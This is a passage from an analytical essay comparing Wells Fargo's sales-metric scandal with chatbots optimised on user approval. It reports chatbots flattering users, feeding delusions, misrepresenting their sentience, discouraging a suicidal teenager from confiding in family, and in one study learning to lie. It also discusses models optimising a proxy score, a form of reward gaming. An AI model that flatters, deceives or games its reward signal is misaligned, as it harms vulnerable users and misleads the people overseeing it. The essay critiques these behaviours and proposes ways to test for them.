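### What heavy use does to people

Return visits to a flattering chatbot would be a good sign if they left people better off. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 981 people who agreed to use ChatGPT daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. But the participants chose how much to use it, and people who are already lonely or unhappy may talk to a chatbot more.

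Ibrahim and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People with the flattering chatbot reported feeling increasingly understood by it. At the end, they were almost as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral chatbot.

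That difference of 0.19 points is small, and people in the flattering group spent as much time with others as before. But flattery slightly lowered their satisfaction with other parts of their lives, and a dashboard of ratings would have shown only an improvement, because they found the conversations more helpful and felt better after each session. The trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours a day.

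Evidence about those people comes mostly from records of conversations that went badly. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines long exchanges in which users became caught up in delusions. After a message in which the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After a message in which the chatbot misrepresented its sentience, it was more than 50 per cent longer. These are correlations, and people who were already deeply involved may have prompted such messages. But a signal that rewards any answer the user replies to would count many of these messages as successes.

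In late 2025 OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07 per cent of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. An A/B test on 100,000 typical users would include only about 70 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a new version seriously harmed them and pleased everyone else slightly, average approval would go up.

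### What the lawsuits allege

By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who took his own life that April, sued in August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT sometimes suggested he call a crisis line, but also discouraged him from telling his family how he felt. He began talking to it about suicide in March, so the update OpenAI withdrew in late April can't have started those conversations.

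After the Raines sued OpenAI for the wrongful death of their son, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Anything that keeps a vulnerable person talking for hours can therefore also make the safeguards less reliable. The suit is still an accusation, and OpenAI's admission doesn't establish that the company caused his death or tuned ChatGPT to prolong such conversations.

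The reporters found nearly 50 people who had gone through a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Some crises would happen anyway among hundreds of millions of users, and a collection of cases can't show how many the chatbot caused or made worse. In several cases, though, the delusion included things the chatbot had said. It told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation, and a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet.

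OpenAI had reason to expect some of this. In 2020 its staff had argued about Replika, an app for making AI friends that used OpenAI's technology, after seeing how dependent some users had become. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at the company, told the reporters that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Her account resembles the warnings at Wells Fargo, but it is one former employee's judgement, and other staff argued at the time that adults should be free to choose.

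### The companies' case for watching return visits

The best defence of these measures is that people generally go back to things that help them. OpenAI stated in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that it did not judge success by time spent or clicks. It cared more about whether people had done what they came for, and pointed out that less time in the product is often a sign that ChatGPT worked. It did track how regularly people came back, which it took as a sign that they found ChatGPT useful.

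Return visits are a better measure of whether a chatbot helps people than time spent. A chatbot that explains lab results in two minutes serves the patient better than one that takes twenty, and a patient who got a clear answer is likely to come back with the next question. But the measure fails when people return for something other than help, such as a pupil who comes back because the chatbot does her homework.

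Return visits also make a poor check on thumbs-ups. Tracking them over several weeks would expose flattery only if people stopped coming back once it proved useless. HH did well on both thumbs-ups and return visits in its test. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people who rated flattering answers more highly also said they were more likely to return. Wells Fargo's bankers had to fake deposits to get bad accounts past the funding check, but a flattering chatbot may pass a check on return visits without any fakery.

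Some of OpenAI's decisions support its claim that it doesn't simply pursue approval. It made GPT-5 less validating, although some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. It also added reminders to take a break during long sessions. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the company was going ahead with retiring GPT-4o despite protests from people who loved it. About 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people, still chose the old model every day. Losing some of them would hardly show on a dashboard, so OpenAI risked less by retiring GPT-4o than by releasing GPT-5.

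But competition made user numbers harder to ignore. In October 2025, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and wrote that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a list of goals, including raising daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. The company also aimed to reach one billion weekly users by then. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports (1)* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that it missed that target.

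In December Altman declared a more urgent "code red". He wanted "better use of user signals", a phrase that Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* quotes from the Wall Street Journal. Futurism took it to mean a push for engagement even if it meant more flattery, but the phrase alone doesn't establish that, since a thumbs-down on a wrong answer is also a user signal. It does show that OpenAI still wanted to learn from users' reactions seven months after it had blamed those reactions for a bad release.

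Advertising could strengthen the incentive. A subscriber pays the same for ten minutes a day as for three hours, and longer use costs the company more. But a company that sells advertisements can usually show more of them the longer people stay. OpenAI was planning to introduce advertising in 2025, but Fortune (2025) reported that the code red had delayed those plans while the company worked on ChatGPT.

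### How this differs from the bank

Wells Fargo's count was partly false because it included accounts that customers had never agreed to. Chatbot users, by contrast, mostly give their thumbs-ups willingly and would probably give them again, so an auditor who checked each one with the user would find nothing wrong.

The pressure also works differently. A banker who was short of her goal had to decide whether to cheat, and most apparently didn't. Training adjusts a model towards whatever scores well without any such decision, so shame and fear of getting caught don't restrain it. OpenAI's engineers faced growth targets, but neither the company's accounts nor the employees' suggest that anyone falsified a figure to meet them. A slightly wrong mixture of training signals and a decision to trust favourable test results were enough to produce the April release.

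Chatbot users are also less able to expose the problem than Wells Fargo's customers were. A customer who discovers an account he never opened knows that something is wrong and can complain, but a user whose chatbot has persuaded him that he was right to insult his brother may be grateful for the advice. The person worst affected may be the brother, who doesn't get an apology and can't rate the chatbot's answer. HH was so crude that users mocked it in public, which exposed the problem.

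OpenAI's case therefore fits the view that a number replaced the strategy better than the view that impossible targets caused the harm. The company treated users' approval as evidence that the model was better, and overruled people whose job was to notice other things. That could be surrogation, but it could also be an ordinary mistake about how much to trust a few testers' impressions, since OpenAI knew that its tests were only a proxy for usefulness and had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time. OpenAI publicly admitted the mistake within a week, while Wells Fargo's leaders did not admit theirs in fourteen years.

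### Stopping a release that has good numbers

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block releases over personality or reliability problems, even when A/B tests look good. This would give testers' impressions more weight than they had in April. But the company didn't say how many testers would have to express unease to block a release, and the people who decide also have growth targets.

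A more definite rule appears in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026), a paper on training a well-being chatbot. Its developers rewarded a mixture of longer-term outcomes, including signs of therapeutic progress, so the chatbot could not score highly just by keeping users. They also decided to stop the experiment if distress or complaints rose. They acknowledge that the same method could serve a company that wanted only engagement.

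People who enjoy the flattery probably wouldn't complain about it, so a company also needs checks that don't depend on what users think. It can test whether a chatbot gives up a correct answer under pressure, as Naveed and Fain did, or whether it sides with people most others would judge to be in the wrong. Williams and colleagues' results suggest the company should run such tests on conversations with vulnerable users as well as typical ones. A company that acted on the results might have to accept lower satisfaction scores, because the version that did best under pressure in Naveed and Fain's tests also satisfied people least.

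## How far one bank's case can support a general claim

Writers on AI were using Wells Fargo as a warning three years before ChatGPT appeared. Whether the warning was justified depends on what happened at other banks and on how closely the companies that use or sell AI resemble Wells Fargo.

### Who first applied the case to AI

The comparison seems to have begun with a September 2019 blog post by Rachel Thomas of the University of San Francisco, *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI*. Thomas (2019) argued that most AI methods work by optimising metrics, and that AI can be "even too efficient" at this. She gave Wells Fargo one paragraph, as an example of how metrics favour the short term. Her other examples included YouTube, which treated hours watched as a sign of happy viewers, and essay-marking software that gave good marks to gibberish.

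She took the bank's story from Harris and Tayler's article, including their doubtful claim that the bank used cross-selling only to measure long-term relationships. She also wrote that employees had opened 3.5 million fraudulent accounts. That figure is the bank's later count of accounts that may have been unauthorised, which added 1.4 million newly found accounts to the original 2.1 million.

Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, repeated the paragraph almost word for word but added a reason to expect worse from AI. Engineers train a model by adjusting it until a numerical score improves, so training is by definition "a process in which a measure is the target". This is a good reason to worry about a chatbot trained on thumbs-ups, but a weaker one to worry about a chess program trained to win, because winning is the aim. It doesn't apply to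 adoption dashboards, where the people being measured adjust their own behaviour.

An earlier paper, *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018), reached a similar conclusion without mentioning the bank. It compared the rewards that engineers give AI systems with the contracts that employers give people. Both are incomplete because nobody can foresee every situation or measure everything that matters. The paper drew on Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of employees with several tasks, which would hold even if the scandal had never happened.

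MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *What AI Can Teach Us About Designing Better KPIs* suggests that companies could avoid Wells Fargo's mistakes by copying AI engineers. For instance, engineers often stop training a model once its results on fresh data get worse, and a company could drop a target in the same way. But the article says the bank rewarded employees for selling eight products per customer, which confuses the ambition the bank announced to investors with the sales goals its bankers worked to. The article also recommends minimum targets with no reward for exceeding them. The Chinese medical-device company set a target of that kind, 200 queries a month, and staff padded their totals to reach it.

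*AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) lists real-world parallels for test scenarios and places the bank's $3 billion settlement next to a scenario about fraudulent users. The paper uses the bank as an example of fraud, without reference to metrics.

### The argument in full

None of these writers spells out how to get from the bank to AI. The argument would have to go something like this:

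1. Wells Fargo had a loose count, hard targets for raising it, and leaders who didn't act on warnings.
2. These features caused the harm to its customers.
3. Companies that use or sell AI have the same features.
4. Similar harm is therefore likely at those companies.

Hardly anyone disputes the description of the bank. The claims about cause and resemblance are less certain, and the conclusion depends on both. Someone who is 70 per cent sure that the features described caused the harm, and 50 per cent sure that a particular AI company shares them, should be only about 35 per cent sure that the argument applies to that company (assuming the two judgements are independent). The company might still harm people in some other way, but the Wells Fargo case would not be a reason to expect that.

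Showing that such harm is *possible* takes much less evidence. The Wells Fargo case alone shows that a large, closely regulated and widely admired company can cheat its customers for fourteen years while its published numbers look excellent.

### What the regulator found at other banks

If a loose count and weak oversight were enough to cause mass fraud, it should have happened at other banks too. After the September 2016 settlements, the OCC examined sales practices at more than 40 large and mid-size banks. The review took about 18 months and covered checking, savings and money-market accounts, credit cards, mortgages and car loans.

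Joseph Otting, by then head of the OCC, described the results to Congress in June 2018. According to the hearing transcript, *Financial Industry Regulation* (House Financial Services Committee, 2018), the banks had opened between 500 and 600 million accounts over the three years in question. The OCC found problems with fewer than 20,000 of them, and fewer than half of those were unauthorised. Otting said his staff "did not find pervasive or systemic issues" with improper account openings.

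Ten thousand accounts across 40 banks is an average of 250 per bank, or about one in every 50,000 new accounts. At that rate, Wells Fargo would have had to open 175 billion accounts to produce 3.5 million unauthorised ones.

The two figures measure different things, though. Wells Fargo's 3.5 million includes genuine accounts that looked suspicious. The OCC hasn't explained how it searched, and if its examiners looked only at samples, the real total could be much higher than 10,000. American Banker's *Credit cards draw regulators’ focus in review of unauthorized accounts* quotes an OCC summary, obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, which says that in many cases banks believed customers had consented but had no proof. The three years probably began after the Los Angeles Times published its 2013 articles, so some banks may have corrected their practices by then.

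Wells Fargo stands out from the other banks even under assumptions that favour it. If the OCC missed 99 of every 100 unauthorised accounts, and only a tenth of Wells Fargo's suspect accounts were unauthorised, the other banks would average 25,000 each and Wells Fargo would have 350,000, fourteen times as many. Its size and the longer period its own search covered would explain part of that gap, but probably not most of it.

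The other banks had some of the same weaknesses. According to the Los Angeles Times (2018), Otting told lawmakers in a letter that some banks gave employees credit for accounts that customers never used. Some also gave credit for accounts funded with a transfer from another account at the same bank, which is how Wells Fargo's bankers made false accounts look real. An OCC spokesman told American Banker that before 2016 few banks had managed the risks of their sales practices across the whole company (*Wells Fargo not alone*).

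A loose count and patchy oversight were fairly common, but fraud on Wells Fargo's scale apparently was not. Harder goals, or harsher treatment of people who missed them, could explain the difference, as Wells Fargo's independent directors would predict. The OCC's summary says that tying pay to sales targets can motivate misconduct, and the spokesman listed short-term sales promotions without adequate controls among the common causes of accounts opened without proof of consent. CBS News' *Wells Fargo Isn't The Only Bank With Fake Accounts, Regulators Say* goes further and blames "heavy sales pressure" at the other banks. But the OCC has never published how demanding any bank's goals were, so outsiders can't check whether the banks with the hardest goals had the most unauthorised accounts.

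The OCC has published very little else. It sent the banks 252 formal notices of problems to fix, and five more to the whole industry, but took no public enforcement action and named no bank. Representative Carolyn Maloney called the number of notices "staggering". Otting answered that the agency was tracking about 4,000 such notices at the time, and could not tell her whether every bank in the review had received one. Eight Democratic senators asked for more detail. American Banker's *Banks took wide-ranging actions to head off more sales abuses* quotes them as saying that the lack of detail left people "blind to the possibility" of an industry-wide problem. When the OCC found nothing systemic, it was partly judging its own work, because it had supervised these banks throughout.

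### The view that cross-selling was sound but badly managed

Wells Fargo didn't invent cross-selling, which Citicorp, later part of Citigroup, was encouraging in the late 1970s. Philip Zweig, biographer of Citicorp's chief executive at the time, saw "nothing inherently wrong" with the practice. In Fortune's *Wells Fargo’s Overhaul Could Cut into Profits* (2016), he blamed the scandal on greed, perverse incentives, a lack of controls and "just plain bad management". Michael Moebs, a former Wells Fargo executive who later advised the bank for two decades, thought its quotas would have suited selling cars better than selling car loans, because a bank has to keep serving the customer after the sale.

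The OCC's findings mostly support Zweig. Many of the reviewed banks presumably cross-sold, and they don't seem to have produced millions of false accounts. But "bad management" is easy to diagnose afterwards. Until 2013 outsiders had mostly seen that Wells Fargo's cross-sell ratio was far ahead of its rivals', and many would have called that good management. The explanation is useful only if it helps us recognise a badly managed bank before we know the outcome.

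The consultant David Kerstein also defends cross-selling, but in *Get Over Wells Fargo Already and Start Cross-Selling Again* (2019) he says that at too many banks the effort to deepen relationships had "devolved into product pushing". Staff asked customers a few questions and then took the first chance to sell them something. Kerstein advises banks on selling, so he has little reason to exaggerate the problem.

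A customer who gives in and accepts a card she doesn't need has authorised it, so she would not appear among the OCC's 10,000. Such sales may have been common at banks that had no scandal. If so, those banks are a better guide than Wells Fargo to what usually happens when a company pushes to raise a count that only loosely measures value. For AI, that would suggest many wasted queries and somewhat flattering chatbots, and only occasionally something as bad as Wells Fargo.

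### What studying only a failure leaves out

People study Wells Fargo because it failed, which makes it a poor guide to how often companies like it fail. If 20 banks set very hard sales goals, ten of them might end up with a huge fraud, or only one might. A researcher who studies a single fraudulent bank from this group would find hard goals and fake accounts in either case, although the risk is 50 per cent in the first and 5 per cent in the second. To tell whether hard goals raise the risk, she would also need to look at banks with modest goals. If one in 20 of those had a huge fraud too, a 5 per cent risk among the banks with hard goals would be no higher than usual.

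Hindsight adds to the problem, because a failed company has many features and most of them can be made to look like causes. Wells Fargo had independent divisions, a folksy vocabulary and long-serving executives. Executives had credited the independent divisions with helping the bank through the 2008 financial crisis. A few years later, investigators named the same arrangement as a cause of the scandal, and both views may be correct.

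Adding more cases strengthens the general claim a little. Thomas and Uminsky describe how England's health service set targets for waiting times in emergency departments in the 2000s. Some hospitals cancelled operations to free staff for the emergency room, and some kept patients waiting outside in ambulances. Official figures showed 90 per cent of patients seen in under four hours, but only 69 per cent of patients surveyed said they had been. This shows that gaming isn't peculiar to banks or sales bonuses. But somebody picked this case too because it was a failure, and we can learn more from such cases about how targets go wrong than about how often they do.

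Although Wells Fargo is a single case, it had thousands of branches and years of misconduct, so researchers can compare different branches and periods within the bank. For example, its January sales campaigns produced poor accounts. The bank had much the same managers, products and culture in January as in March, so these don't explain the poor accounts. Higher targets are a likely reason, though other things about January could have contributed. This is decent evidence that pressure produced poor accounts at Wells Fargo, but it doesn't show that the pressure produced forgeries, or that another company's staff would react in the same way.

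The bias can also make the danger look smaller than it is. The public learned about the false accounts because a dismissed worker contacted a newspaper. If a company does harm that leaves no such trail, nobody writes a case study about it, and a count of known scandals misses it. It seems a real possibility that flattering chatbots do this kind of harm.

### How far AI companies resemble the bank

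Some differences between the bank and AI companies make the comparison weaker, and others suggest that AI could be harder to put right.

The clearest difference is legal. Forging a customer's signature is a crime, and US law also forbids banks to issue credit cards that nobody asked for. A claims handler who types pointless queries breaks a company rule at most. A chatbot that tells a man he was right to insult his brother will usually break no law, although courts may yet hold AI companies liable for serious injuries. The law probably deterred many bankers, and it gave the authorities offences to punish once they looked. It does much less to deter flattery by chatbots, and gives the authorities much less to punish.

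That could change. In 1958 Bank of America sent 60,000 unrequested credit cards to people around Fresno, California, some of whom cut them up and mailed them back. This was bold marketing at the time, but sending people credit cards they haven't requested is now illegal.

People also bring to work a sense of what is acceptable. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine someone paid to carry boxes across a room. She will walk round a vase in her way, though her contract doesn't mention vases, because she would feel guilty about breaking it and might have to pay for it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock it over. Such scruples probably held back most of Wells Fargo's staff. The contrast is less sharp than in 2018, because language models now learn a good deal about human norms from what people have written, although Williams and colleagues' chatbot still learned to lie.

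The bank's misconduct is easier to prove because an investigator can pick an account from the records and ask the customer whether he wanted it, and in principle could do so for every account. AI companies often hold far more detailed records, down to each word of a conversation. A log would show that the homework chatbot praised a pupil's essay, and a teacher could say whether the essay deserved it. But asking the pupil a single question would not settle whether the praise helped her.

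The bank also gained almost nothing from the false accounts. The Wealth Advisor's *Fake Accounts Still Haunt Wells Fargo*, which reprints a Bloomberg column, calls this "an odd kind of villainy", because the bank pressed its staff to open accounts in the hope of getting real ones that would bring in revenue. Padded AI use is just as useless to the employer that pays for it, but flattery by an AI product can bring in real revenue if it persuades someone to keep a subscription. The bank's case may therefore understate the risk from product dashboards, since Wells Fargo took fourteen years to get rid of the goals behind the false accounts even though it would have been better off without those accounts.

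Wells Fargo would have needed to retrain tens of thousands of employees to change its sales habits, whereas an AI company can change its product for everyone within a day or so, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. It can also introduce a fault that quickly. If a product has 800 million weekly users and a new version gives harmful advice to one in 10,000 of them, 80,000 people will receive that advice in the first week, before anyone has had time to write a warning memorandum like the one Wells Fargo ignored in 2004.

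AI companies may resemble Wells Fargo most closely in their audience. They cite usage to investors, as the bank did with its cross-sell ratio, and a number that investors follow is awkward to correct. Suppose a company reports 100 million weekly users and finds that 10 million of them only opened the app by accident. Leaving them out would be more honest, but it would look like a 10 per cent fall. Companies that only buy AI have less reason to protect a usage figure. JPMorgan Chase even said on an earnings call that it was advising staff to think twice about how they used AI, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Wants Employees to Go Easy on AI Usage* (2026).

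### Evidence that would make the inference stronger

The OCC already holds some of the most useful evidence. It could publish an anonymised table of the 40 or so banks, showing how many branches met their sales goals, whether unused accounts counted towards pay, and how many unauthorised accounts examiners found. If unauthorised accounts were much more common at banks where few branches met their goals, the case for blaming hard targets would no longer rest on one bank. The OCC could also compare the remedies the banks have tried since 2016. Some now reward teams instead of individuals, and some have built "sales practices dashboards" to spot misconduct.

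For AI, we lack a comparison between employers that set usage targets and employers that don't, though both kinds exist. Wells Fargo doesn't require its staff to use AI, according to Traders Union's *Wells Fargo scales AI literacy push as it weighs productivity gains*, which relays a Business Insider report. But a bank without a target and a technology company with one differ in so many ways that comparing them would prove little. Researchers would do better to choose similar companies before anyone knows how they will fare, then follow all of them, including those where nothing notable happens.

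A single employer could run a better test. The insurance company might divide its 400 claims handlers into 40 teams of ten and give them all the same assistant and training. It would set a target of thirty queries a week for 20 teams chosen at random. After six months, outside reviewers would reopen 50 claims from each team, or 1,000 from each half. If they found 80 badly settled claims in the half with the target and 50 in the other, the target would probably be harming customers. If the half with the target had typed more pointless queries but settled claims just as well, the target would be harming only the insurer's budget, and Wells Fargo would be the wrong comparison.

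AI companies often run randomised tests of this kind, but mostly to learn what people like. The homework company could give some pupils a chatbot trained partly on thumbs-ups and others a version trained without them, then compare their marks a term later in tests set by their schools. If pupils liked the first chatbot better but learned less from it, that would be much stronger evidence against training chatbots on users' approval than any case from a bank.
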